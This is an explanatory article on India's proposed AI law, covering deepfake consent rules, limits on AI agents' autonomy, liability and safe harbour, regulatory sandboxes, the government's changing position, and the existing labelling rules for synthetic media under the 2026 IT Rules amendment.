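# India's proposed AI law: deepfakes, AI agents, liability and regulatory sandboxes

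## What is India's proposed AI law?

India's proposed AI law is a statute on artificial intelligence that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is preparing. No text is public, and most of what is known about what it might contain comes from one newspaper article. On 22 July 2026, The Indian Express reported that MeitY was exploring a standalone law, separate from the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main statute on electronic communication and online platforms. According to the newspaper, the ministry was considering consent rules for deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that show people doing or saying things they didn't. It was also considering limits on how independently AI systems may act, supervised testing of risky uses, and rules on who is responsible for what an AI model produces.

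The article's headline was "Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes under new law". "The Centre" is the usual Indian name for the national government, and "weighs" means it was still considering these measures. Within days, study notes for India's civil service examination summarised the article, including Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026) and Ease My Prep's *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes* (2026). The notes agree on nearly every element, which suggests that they summarise the article correctly, but they don't independently confirm it because they all rely on the same reporting. The newspaper introduced the news with "The Indian Express has learnt", a phrase Indian papers use for information from unnamed sources.

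Officials had already spoken on the record about plans for a law before the Indian Express report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who heads MeitY, said in June 2026 that India might need a new legal framework for AI. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary and most senior civil servant, said the time had probably come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He would not give a date, and pointed out that officials can only prepare a draft. Six days later he announced that MeitY would open discussions with interested groups and begin drafting, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). The list of the law's possible contents, however, came from unnamed sources, and the ministry has been slow to replace it with something official. A consultation paper that Vaishnaw promised in October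 had still not appeared on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

MeitY is the natural body to draft such a law. *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), by the law firm AZB & Partners, explains that MeitY makes and carries out national policy on information technology. It also administers the IT Act, writes rules under it and occasionally sends online platforms advisories about AI. But it does not supervise AI the way a central bank supervises banks. India has no single AI regulator, as the law firm CMS notes in *AI laws and regulation in India*. A general AI law would therefore have to fit alongside measures from several bodies. AZB & Partners' tracker covers measures from MeitY and four others, including the competition authority and the national computer emergency response team.

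### The reported elements

MeitY's first step was reportedly to ask its cyber laws division to review the IT Act and the rules under it for gaps. The division also worked on the government's existing rules for AI-generated media, as shown by the Hindi words for "cyber laws" in the file reference on MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), a set of corrections to those rules. MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding set of principles from November 2025, had already called for a review of legal gaps and for new laws as risks develop, according to the coaching institute Anantam IAS in *India's Emerging AI Law*.

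The consent proposal concerns synthetically generated information (SGI), the Indian legal term for audio or video that a computer has created or altered so that it looks or sounds real. SGI includes a cloned voice of a bank manager asking a customer for a password, but not routine colour correction of a holiday film. The legal definition also excludes pure text, such as a chatbot's written answer. MeitY is considering a "consent-based framework" for such media. Ease My Prep's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), a second note on the same article, gives as the reason that most deepfakes use people's images or videos without their permission.

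Labelling a clip does not make up for a lack of consent. Anantam IAS explains that a label tells viewers a clip is synthetic, while consent concerns whether anyone could use the person's face or voice in the first place. A clearly labelled fake can still humiliate the person in it. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) gives only partial help. It requires informed consent for much handling of personal data, but it does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so a photograph on an open social media account is largely unprotected against copying by AI companies and deepfake makers. Ease My Prep reports that consent and data ownership are among the issues the government thinks need more study. It is still an open question who would have to obtain consent. It could be the person who makes the clip, the company whose tool generates it, the platform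 that carries it, or some combination.

The article's headline also mentioned "curbs" on AI autonomy. These concern AI agents, systems that use tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little supervision. Legal60's *Agentic AI Practical Approaches to Liability under Indian Law* gives the example of a user who connects an email account and a calendar to an agent and asks it to arrange meetings within a certain period, leaving the agent to work out the steps. A user may notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent with access to the user's bank account may send money before the user notices a mistake.

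The government reportedly still has to decide how much autonomy AI agents should have and whether they may retain and reuse data. An agent that books a hospital appointment, for example, may need a patient's medical details for ten minutes, but if it keeps them, they may turn up later in an unrelated task. Some of the study notes repeat the headline's word "curbs", but none describes a specific curb that the government has in mind, such as a spending cap, a list of forbidden actions or a rule that a human must approve certain steps. Anantam IAS recommends controls of this kind, including human approval before an agent transfers money or refuses someone a benefit, but these are the institute's own suggestions, not MeitY's.

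Vision IAS writes that India is examining Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI as a possible model for its own rules on agents. This is the least well supported item on the list, because none of the other study notes on the article mentions Singapore. Even if Vision IAS is right, examining the framework commits MeitY to very little.

The package includes regulatory sandboxes, which are limited live tests of products under a regulator's supervision and conditions. For instance, a bank might offer an AI loan adviser to 500 volunteers for six months while the regulator watches the results. MeitY plans to consult the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which regulates banking and payments, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates securities markets, about sandboxes for high-risk AI applications. Both regulators already run sandboxes.

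Descriptions of sandboxes differ in how much freedom they suggest. SuperKalam's *AI law may cover agent autonomy, deepfakes* defines one as a place to test products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences, while Anantam IAS stresses that a sandbox is not a general exemption from the law. These descriptions are compatible, and the freedom a sandbox gives depends largely on which duties the regulator relaxes and for how long. The reported plan covers finance and public services but names only two regulators, both financial. A test of AI for processing welfare claims, for example, would need another supervisor, which the study notes do not identify.

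### Why liability needs a fresh start

Liability depends on two older legal ideas. An *intermediary* is a service that stores, transmits or gives access to other people's information. The statutory definition, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 2(1)(w) in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record "on behalf of another person". Its examples include internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. The Delhi research group PRS Legislative Research notes in its *Rules and Regulations Review* that the definition also covers social media sites.

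*Safe harbour* is an intermediary's conditional protection from liability for what its users post. It comes from section 79 of the IT Act, reproduced in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), an entry in a UN legislation database. If a user uploads a video that defames a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper can sue the user, but the platform is not liable as long as it has met the Act's conditions, such as taking due care and removing unlawful material once it has proper notice.

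That arrangement assumes that somebody else supplied the words or pictures. AI models fit this assumption poorly because, according to Ease My Prep, they "editorialise" their responses, which are hard to trace back to a source. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for the shopkeeper, the falsehood may not have come from any user or web page. Someone should presumably be held responsible for the damage, but section 79 does not clearly identify who.

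Some AI services may still qualify for safe harbour. The government's position is that this depends on the nature of the service and what the AI system does in it, as junior minister Jitin Prasada said in reply to a parliamentary question, Nadkarni reports. A site that only hosts its users' AI-made pictures looks much like any other platform, while a company whose model composes the answers has a weaker claim to protection.

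MeitY has asked two private-sector legal experts to submit separate drafts of a liability framework, which suggests that the ministry wants to compare approaches before choosing one. It had no reported preference at the time of the report. The drafts will have to cover at least two kinds of company, developers that build AI models and deployers that use those models in a service. For example, a bank that rents a model from a technology firm and uses it to answer customers is a deployer. If the model gives a customer ruinous advice, either company could plausibly blame the other.

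### An Act of Parliament and the rules made under it

The July report described options under study and did not include a draft bill. Readers could easily misread it as saying that India was about to start regulating deepfakes, or that a finished AI law was on the way. SuperKalam encourages the second misreading by opening with the claim that MeitY "drafts" a comprehensive law.

Labelling of AI-generated media is already compulsory in India. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules, the government's 2021 rules for online platforms, and since 20 February platforms have had to label synthetically generated information (SGI), according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. It is less clear whether labelling must be *continuous*, with the label visible for as long as the picture is. Vision IAS lists continuous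 labelling among measures the government had already taken, but earlier the same month The Pioneer described it as a proposal still to be adopted.

The government can make labels compulsory without a new law, but it might still want one because of the difference between an Act and rules. An Act is a law that Parliament passes. It begins as a bill, which both houses must approve. The opening of the Parliament of India's *Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), for example, includes the words "BE it enacted by Parliament". The government makes rules, and it can do so only when an Act gives it the power. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, which was then responsible for the subject, cited sections 87 and 79 of the IT Act as the source of that power at the start of *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011). MeitY relied on section 87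 again for the February 2026 amendment, according to Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

For safe harbour, Parliament amended the IT Act and the government filled in the details through rules. The *IT Amendment Act 2008* (2008) introduced the present definition of an intermediary, and the same round of changes exempted intermediaries from liability for other people's information. The 2011 rules set out the care an intermediary must take to keep its exemption. The IT Rules followed in 2021, and the 2026 amendment added duties about synthetic media.

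Rules are quicker to introduce than a new law. The February amendment took effect ten days after MeitY published it, whereas Krishnan could not guess when a separate AI law might appear. But rules can reach only as far as the Act behind them. CMS points out that the 2026 duties apply only to intermediaries. MeitY enforces these duties indirectly, because a platform that ignores them risks losing its safe harbour. That is a strong threat to a social network that would have to answer for millions of users' posts, but a much weaker one to a company that builds a model and hosts nothing for anyone, because it may have no safe harbour to lose.

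Rules are also more open to legal challenge than an Act of Parliament. While the labelling rules were still a draft, legal experts told a newspaper that the rules could be challenged in court because the IT Act does not specifically deal with AI. Financial Express' *New AI law to be modelled on IT Act*, from November 2025, reported that a full law would follow to avoid that risk. An Act would remove this objection, although courts could still test it against the Constitution, for example on free speech. It could also place duties directly on developers and deployers or give injured people a new right to compensation, which rules under the IT Act cannot easily do.

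If a new Act follows the pattern of the IT Act, it will probably state the main duties and leave much of the detail to rules that MeitY writes later. Companies could then know that a synthetic voice requires consent but still have to wait to learn what form the consent must take.

The table lists each reported element beside India's existing law and guidance. MeitY has not said which existing provisions it would keep, so the new law may not replace everything in the middle column.

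| Element | What The Indian Express reported | What already exists | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI statute | MeitY is exploring a law outside the IT Act, and its cyber laws division is looking for gaps in the present one | The IT Act and IT Rules; data protection, consumer, copyright and criminal law; the non-binding AI Governance Guidelines | Scope, wording and timetable; how the new Act would fit with the IT Act |
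| Consent for synthetic media | MeitY is considering a consent-based framework | Compulsory labels for SGI; platform duties against certain deceptive and intimate fakes; the DPDP Act, which does not cover data that people have made public themselves | Who must obtain consent, for which uses and with what exceptions |
| Autonomy of AI agents | The government will weigh how much autonomy agents should have | No statute specific to AI; the IT Act applies to AI as it does to other technology | Which actions to limit, and whether the limits bind the developer, the deployer or the user |
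| Data retention by agents | The government will weigh whether agents may keep and reuse data | The DPDP Act, which takes effect in phases | What an agent may keep after a task, and for how long |
| Sandboxes | MeitY will consult RBI and SEBI on tests in finance and public services | RBI and SEBI sandboxes | Who would supervise tests in public services, and which duties a test could relax |
| Liability | Two private-sector legal experts are to submit separate draft frameworks | Safe harbour for intermediaries under section 79; its application to an AI service depends on what the service does | How to divide responsibility among developer, deployer, platform and user |
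| Foreign model | India is examining Singapore's framework for AI agents, according to Vision IAS alone | References to international technical standards in the AI Governance Guidelines | Whether India would adopt any of Singapore's approach, and whether as binding law |

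## Why does the government now want a separate AI law, and is one needed?

Officials have given two reasons on the record for wanting a separate AI law. Vaishnaw, the minister, argues that the IT Act dates from a different technological era. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, argues that existing law was adequate for the first problems AI caused but may not be for newer ones. Neither has explained what changed between December 2025, when Krishnan said he would rather avoid a new law, and June 2026, when Vaishnaw called for one.

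Whether India needs a separate law depends on how much the law would cover. A short Act that placed duties on AI developers and settled who pays for harm would fill gaps that MeitY can't easily fill with rules. A long code covering every use of AI is harder to justify, because other statutes and regulators already deal with many of those uses.

### Mixed signals in 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI" in India. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, which would replace the IT Act and regulate high-risk AI systems. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, attribute such contradictions to disagreement within the government. They interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars for the think tank Carnegie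 India. They found that MeitY preferred a light touch, while other parts of the government wanted more regulation. One official told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks of AI.

On 1 March 2024, with a general election approaching, MeitY became much stricter. It issued official guidance, called an advisory, telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users in India. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, MeitY also wanted platforms to label possible deepfakes and report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

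Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, but MeitY warned that companies ignoring this one could face penalties under the IT Act and other laws. The advisory also left key terms such as "untested" undefined, so a small company adapting an existing model to answer farmers' questions could not tell whether its product counted as untested. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, wrote on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to startups, but his comments did not match its wording. Experts warned that requiring permission would stifle smaller companies.

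MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. It dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day reports, and let companies release unreliable models if they labelled the output as possibly wrong. It kept the ban on using AI to threaten elections and warned that users as well as platforms could face prosecution. An official later told Mohanty and Sahu that the permission requirement resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea.

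Opponents of a new law can cite this episode because the requirement was so poorly drafted that it lasted only two weeks. Supporters can reply that a bill would have exposed the vague wording to debate before anyone had to comply.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY's next major step was more cautious. In July 2025 it appointed a drafting committee and told it to draw on existing laws, review developments abroad and take account of public comments, according to PIB, the government's press office. The ministry published the result on 5 November as MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The Guidelines rest on seven principles, or "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding statements. The committee developed them from a report on AI in finance that the RBI had commissioned, as the law firm JSA explains in JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025). In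 plain terms, they are:

- Trust is the Foundation: people will not use AI widely unless they have reason to trust it.
- People First: AI should serve people, and people should keep oversight of it.
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution.
- Fairness and Equity: AI should not discriminate, and its benefits should reach widely.
- Accountability: it should be clear who answers for an AI system.
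- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should withstand faults and attacks without undue harm to the environment.

Few people would object to any of these principles, but they don't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Suppose a bank has a loan model that predicts defaults well, but the bank cannot explain why the model rejects particular applicants. The bank could cite Innovation over Restraint to launch the model or Understandable by Design to delay it, and the Guidelines do not bind it to either choice.

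The case for relying on existing law is that many AI harms are familiar ones done by new means. A fraudster who clones a bank manager's voice still commits fraud. The drafting committee therefore argued that laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could govern AI. It also preferred sector regulators to a single set of rules for the technology. BestMediaInfo's *MeitY’s new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework* reports that MeitY's stated aim was to empower those regulators and focus on how people use AI. A new AI regulator would have to develop expertise that sector regulators already have, such as the RBI's ability to recognise reckless lending.

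The committee left room for a separate AI law later. *AI Regulation In India* (Bahukhandi, 2026) quotes the key passage, which rejects such a law "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks", then calls for an urgent review of existing laws to find gaps. For example, Indian law bans using prenatal tests to learn the sex of a foetus, in order to prevent sex-selective abortion. An AI model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review that law with AI in mind. It generally recommended filling such gaps with a targeted amendment or regulation.

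This approach works only if regulators enforce existing laws and understand the systems they supervise. The Guidelines rely for technical help on the AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body that tests systems and drafts standards. It belongs to the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to develop the industry. That part received ₹20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees) over five years, roughly 0.2% of the mission's budget, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Sector regulators have their own budgets, but this is little money for the body meant to supply their shared expertise.

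### How the position changed

Two days before MeitY published the Guidelines, Financial Express quoted unnamed officials as saying that a comprehensive AI law would follow the deepfake rules. But on 5 November Krishnan said publicly that "regulation is not the priority today", though the government would legislate if the need arose, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*. On 16 December he told a meeting of the business chamber Assocham that India already had many laws and that he was inclined to avoid another "unless you absolutely have to", as Rediff's *AI Regulation* reports.

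The two accounts may conflict less than they seem. Financial Express wrote of "comprehensive legislation", but the bill it described would deal with deepfakes and other synthetic media and was meant to protect the new rules from legal challenge. Krishnan was answering a broader question about regulating AI. Officials may also have disagreed, as they had in 2024.

In January 2026 Vaishnaw was still arguing that law alone could not govern the digital age. He promoted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines laws with technical tools such as deepfake detectors (Patel, 2026, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*). In April the government created the AI Governance and Economic Group, a high-level body to coordinate ministries. Nadkarni describes the group as part of the structure that a new law would have to fit.

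Vaishnaw changed course in June, when he told the Press Trust of India that some things had been possible under the IT Act but there was now "a requirement for a new law". He said the ministry was talking to industry about it. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position*, pointed out that Vaishnaw had also reversed his 2023 reply to Parliament. Krishnan said on 3 July that "it appears that the time is getting right" for AI regulation. He announced the start of drafting on 9 July, thirteen days before the Indian Express report.

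### What officials said, and what others infer

Vaishnaw's reason was the age of the IT Act. He said "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the Act. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* paraphrases him as saying that the Act may no longer be sufficient for AI's risks and opportunities. That is a reasonable argument for changing the law at some point, but it doesn't explain what changed after December 2025, when the Act was already 25 years old and the ministry still preferred to use it. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was saying AI's risks now warranted a law.

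Krishnan's reason comes closer to explaining the timing. He said MeitY had dealt with its "initial concerns" about AI and cybersecurity by making rules under existing laws, but now felt it might need a new law. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reports that Krishnan linked the change to the technology's evolution and to new threats. Krishnan did not name the threats in the remarks the newspapers carried.

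He did mention deepfakes, but said existing law had handled them adequately so far. That is hard to reconcile with the July report, in which consent rules for deepfakes were one of the main proposals. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026) presents the law as a response to online fraud and deepfakes, but the newspaper supplied that context itself. MeitY may think its labelling rules work but leave the question of consent open, though no official has said so in the reported remarks.

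Some academics suspect that a particular AI model prompted the change. In May 2026 two Indian agencies warned about AI tools that find flaws in software, because a thief could use them to find a weakness before a bank's engineers find and repair it. SEBI's advisory of 5 May named Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example. According to a summary by AZB & Partners, SEBI set up a task force on AI-related cyber risks in the securities market. It told firms in that market to keep checking their systems for weaknesses, test every change before using it and allow connections only from approved sources. Firms should also take AI models' capabilities into account when rehearsing possible attacks.

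CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, published a broader blueprint on 25 May. It advised organisations to repair critical flaws within hours, keep an inventory of their AI systems and prepare for criminals using deepfakes to impersonate people. Both documents were advisory. In early June the RBI went further and gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against the most advanced AI, according to Nadkarni.

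CRG, a group at O.P. Jindal Global University, suggested in notes on these events that the Mythos affair had "possibly" made India realise it lacked a say in how the world regulates AI, and pushed it to make policy more actively. The timing fits, since Vaishnaw spoke within weeks of the warnings. Krishnan made his July remarks at a cybersecurity event, and MeitY later cited developments in advanced AI models when its consultation paper was late, Hindustan Times reports.

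But there is evidence against this explanation. Unnamed officials were already talking about an AI law in November 2025, six months before the warnings. Neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan mentioned Mythos in the reported remarks. None of the measures in the July report deals directly with tools that find software flaws, though limits on AI agents could affect how people use those tools. The warnings may well have made a law seem more urgent, but nobody has shown that they caused the change.

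### The case for a separate law

Although the IT Act is old, it already covers some crimes committed with AI. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the Act is technology-neutral, so it applies to a computer running AI as it does to any other. The home ministry said the Act's offences include identity theft, cheating by impersonation and publishing obscene material. It told the committee that authorities actively use the Act against deepfake pornography and AI-generated phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

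The Act is less useful when nobody has committed a crime. The agriculture ministry told the same committee that farmers hesitate to use AI partly because responsibility is unclear. If an AI adviser recommends the wrong amount of fertiliser and the crop fails, the farmer does not know who should pay. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI, because a system that generates content may be neither a publisher nor an intermediary. Experts they interviewed accepted that India's liability rules needed a significant update. MeitY can't settle who owes a duty to whom by declaring the Act technology-neutral.

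A second argument is that India's AI rules are scattered. The table is a partial list of measures from eight bodies. Its sources are AZB & Partners, Nadkarni, Bahukhandi, the parliamentary committee and *Seeking suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public on draft Regulations* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

| Body | Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election Commission | Labels on AI-generated campaign material | January 2025 | Advisory |
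| SEBI | Responsibility of regulated firms for the AI tools they use, including tools they buy from others | February 2025 | In force |
| RBI | 26 recommendations on AI in finance | August 2025 | Guidance |
| RBI | Principles for managing the risks of models, including AI | June 2026 | Draft |
| MeitY | Labels and other duties for synthetic media | February 2026 | In force |
| Competition Commission | Self-audits to check whether AI tools harm competition | March 2026 | Advisory |
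| CERT-In | Defences against attacks that use AI | May 2026 | Advisory |
| Supreme Court | Rules on AI in the courts | June 2026 | Draft |
| Insurance regulator | Cybersecurity requirements that affect insurers' AI systems | 2026 | Guidelines |

A company that lends money, trades shares and sells insurance might have to check four or five of these documents before launching a chatbot, and work out which ones it must obey. Nadkarni suggests that a central law could give them some structure, for instance by defining terms such as "developer" once so that every regulator uses them the same way.

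The objection to a new law is that it might just add to the existing rules. Britain asks its existing regulators to apply five common AI principles and has created no new explicit legal duties. The law firm White & Case says this approach lets companies deal with regulators they already know, but that the regulators may interpret the same principles differently. India's Guidelines resemble the British model and carry the same risk. The coordination group that the government created in April 2026 may reduce this risk without a new law. But coordination depends on regulators agreeing, while an Act could require them to use common definitions.

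The remaining argument for a law is legal certainty. The deepfake rules may be challenged in court, and the 2024 advisories left companies unsure whether they could be punished for ignoring non-binding guidance. MeitY's draft rules from March 2026, revised in April, would give such guidance more force by making compliance with its advisories and guidelines part of the care a platform must take to keep its safe harbour. Each advisory would have to be in writing and state its legal basis and which platforms it covered. That would improve on the March 2024 advisories, but the ministry could still impose new duties without a vote in Parliament. An Act could limit what MeitY may demand, provided Parliament wrote those limits into it.

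The parliamentary committee gave the idea of an AI law political support but little evidence. After studying AI for more than a year and hearing from over a dozen ministries and departments, it urged the government in its report of 30 March 2026 to look into "comprehensive legislation" against the misuse of AI. It noted that several countries already had binding laws, and mentioned financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, with particular concern for women and children. But the recommendation is a single sentence in the conclusion, and the committee did not explain which misuse existing laws fail to prevent. The government does not have to accept its advice.

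"Comprehensive legislation" could also mean different things. In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, a member of Parliament, introduced her own Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill. According to Bahukhandi, it would create an ethics committee to recommend guidelines, monitor compliance and review cases of misuse or bias. Such a committee might be useful, but it would not by itself settle who should pay for the farmer's failed crop.

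### The case against

A new law could overlap with duties that companies already have, most clearly under the DPDP Act. Besides requiring consent, the Act lets companies that train or run AI on personal data use that data only for the purpose they stated. Penalties run up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). Companies must comply fully by May 2027, so an AI law that arrived soon could make them redesign their consent forms twice. In the securities market, SEBI already holds firms responsible for the consequences of relying on AI output, whether they built the tool or bought it. If a general law divided responsibility differently, a stockbroker could face conflicting rules.

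Parliament can prevent many of these conflicts by stating which law prevails, or by leaving firms under a sector regulator's rules where those are stricter. This work is routine, but drafters have to do it for each statute, and a longer AI law will create more conflicts to resolve.

Companies worry more about cost. None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a standalone AI law, and one warned that "urgency will create problematic regulation". A startup founder argued that India's advantage lies in applications, meaning products built on AI models. Strict duties on deployers would therefore fall on the part of the industry where Indian companies are strongest. Compliance also tends to cost small companies a larger share of their income. If a legal review costs the same for a firm of ten people as for one of ten thousand, only the smaller firm would have to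 consider abandoning its product.

One scholar told Mohanty and Sahu that the claim that regulation stifles innovation was a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies. Some activists also distrusted industry's campaign to regulate itself, and another scholar considered voluntary commitments inadequate because they only list principles. Companies also disagree. Microsoft has called for new laws on highly capable AI models, while Google has asked India for rules in proportion to the risk of each use. Their support suggests that a law aimed at the riskiest uses would meet less resistance than one that covered everything, but it does not show that a law would be cheap, because both companies can afford lawyers more easily than a startup can.

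Most civil society representatives in the Carnegie India interviews agreed with industry that India should not adopt a comprehensive AI law for the time being. One scholar thought a single law for all AI might miss important differences between its uses, and an academic wanted "more guidelines, less hard-coded legislation". The academics still thought AI created new risks that existing laws were poorly equipped to handle, and they wanted regulators to act where harm could be irreversible. Lawyers were split between applying existing law and passing a new one. The interviews date from 2024, before SEBI and CERT-In issued their warnings, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

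Another objection is that a law passed too early may soon be out of date. If Parliament had written one in 2023 around chatbots that answer questions, the law might have barely covered agents that move money. Outlook Business' *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required* reports that Vaishnaw himself once argued for waiting until all sections of society understood AI's threats and potential, saying "only then should we approach legal action".

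The European Union has tried to deal with this problem by regulating AI largely according to risk. Its AI Act sorts AI uses into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans unacceptable uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavier duties on high-risk uses than on limited-risk or minimal-risk ones. The Act applies across sectors and gives developers and deployers different duties. Regulating uses lets legislators continue to cover an activity such as sorting job applications when the technology behind it changes. The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are harder to classify because one model can do thousands of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next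 Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

Other countries have followed a similar path, including Vietnam, whose comprehensive, risk-based AI law is now in force, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). India deliberately avoided this approach in its 2025 Guidelines, as the consultancy EY points out in *AI governance guidelines*. The July report mentioned sandboxes for high-risk uses but not risk levels like the EU's. Sorting uses by risk would answer part of the startups' complaint, because a company whose AI recommends recipes would have few duties. But India would have to decide which uses are high-risk, and companies whose uses were classed as high-risk would contest that decision.

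India could instead amend its existing laws. Mohanty and Sahu report that in 2024 MeitY was considering amending the IT Act because this would take less time than passing a new statute. Amendments suit narrow problems, such as the use of AI to learn the sex of a foetus, especially where a regulator already enforces the relevant law. They can also make broader changes. Parliament amended the IT Act in 2008 to change the definition of an intermediary, and it could add a chapter on AI developers in the same way.

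Duties on developers and rules on compensation therefore need Parliament's approval, and whether they appear in a new Act or an amended one matters less. A separate Act would let MeitY start with definitions made for AI instead of fitting developers into a statute built around intermediaries. MeitY would also not have to wait for a full replacement of the IT Act. The home ministry told the parliamentary committee that the government was still preparing that replacement, the Digital India Act, but Singh (2025) had already reported in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* that work on it had stalled.

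## What labelling and removal rules already apply to AI-generated media?

India already regulates AI-generated media under rules separate from the proposed AI law. Since 20 February 2026, MeitY's amended IT Rules have required AI media tools and online platforms to block some kinds of synthetic media and label the rest. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order. A service that doesn't comply risks losing its safe harbour. In March and April 2026, MeitY published further drafts that would tighten the labelling duty and extend government oversight to ordinary people who post news, but it does not appear to have adopted them.

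MeitY explained the February amendment in a set of FAQs, *IT Act & Rules*. They give helpful examples, but MeitY warns that they are not a legal document and do not change the rules.

### What counts as synthetic media

The new duties cover SGI. The law firm Freshfields, in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, quotes the definition in full. A file is SGI only if it meets all of these conditions:

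- It is a sound recording, an image, a video or something similar.
- Someone used a computer to create or alter it "artificially or algorithmically".
- It "appears to be real, authentic or true".
- It shows a person or an event in a way that people cannot, or probably cannot, tell from the real thing.

The definition does not mention AI or require any intention to deceive. Pasting a politician into a photograph with ordinary editing software also produces SGI. A cartoon of the same politician is not SGI, because nobody would take it for a photograph. An AI-made picture of an imaginary flat in a rental advert could easily deceive a tenant, but it may not be SGI either, since it shows no person and, on most readings, no event.

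MeitY excluded everyday editing, ordinary document work and accessibility features from SGI. Routine or good-faith editing does not create SGI as long as it doesn't materially change or misrepresent the content, so people can crop or brighten a photograph or blur a number plate without adding a label. ThePrint reports that the FAQs also exempt removing background noise and stabilising a shaky video. People may use AI in good faith to prepare presentations, PDFs, training materials and research outputs, including ones with invented examples, unless the result is a false document or electronic record, such as a fake degree certificate. Services may also add subtitles, translations or audio descriptions for blind viewers if they don't alter the material part of the recording.

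Some content is hard to classify. The FAQs list a realistic AI reconstruction of an event as SGI but exclude educational material with illustrative content. A history teacher who generates lifelike footage of Gandhi's 1930 Salt March could find support for either classification, and would be wise to label it. *AI generated content and combating deepfakes* (Nishith Desai Associates, 2026) identifies a similar difficulty with satire and re-enactments, where viewers will disagree about whether a particular clip looks real.

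The definition leaves out pure text, but a chatbot's invented news story could still be unlawful under another law, according to Mondaq's *AI and accountability*. JSA (2026) suggests the definition may even cover text that results in a false document or electronic record.

### What tools and platforms must do

The blocking and labelling duties apply to any intermediary whose service lets users create, alter, publish or share SGI, including image generators and social networks. Nishith Desai Associates think the wording could also cover messaging services, listing sites and cloud storage. Whether every AI generator counts as an intermediary is a separate question that matters for liability.

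Every intermediary must now remind users at least once every three months, instead of once a year, what happens if they break its terms or the law. A service that handles synthetically generated information (SGI) must also warn users that if they make or share prohibited material, they may lose their accounts and the service may disclose their identity to the victim. It may also have to report certain offences to the authorities.

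The service must then try to stop prohibited SGI with "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures, such as automated filters. MeitY prohibits:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images that the person did not agree to, and other obscene or sexually explicit material;
- false documents and electronic records, such as forged identity cards;
- material that helps people make or obtain explosives, arms or ammunition;
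- deceptive depictions of a real person or event, such as a clip of a minister making a statement the minister never made, or footage of a riot that never took place.

The word "reasonable" leaves room for mistakes. A company is not necessarily in breach if its filter misses one cleverly disguised forgery, but it would struggle to defend having no filter.

SGI outside the prohibited categories is lawful, but the service must label it. The label can be a visible on-screen notice for video and pictures, or a spoken notice at the start for audio. Where technically feasible, the service must also embed a permanent provenance marker (metadata or another identifier) that shows which intermediary's system made or altered the file. The service may not let users remove the label or the marker. The FAQs give two examples of banned features, a "remove watermark" button and an option to export without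 metadata.

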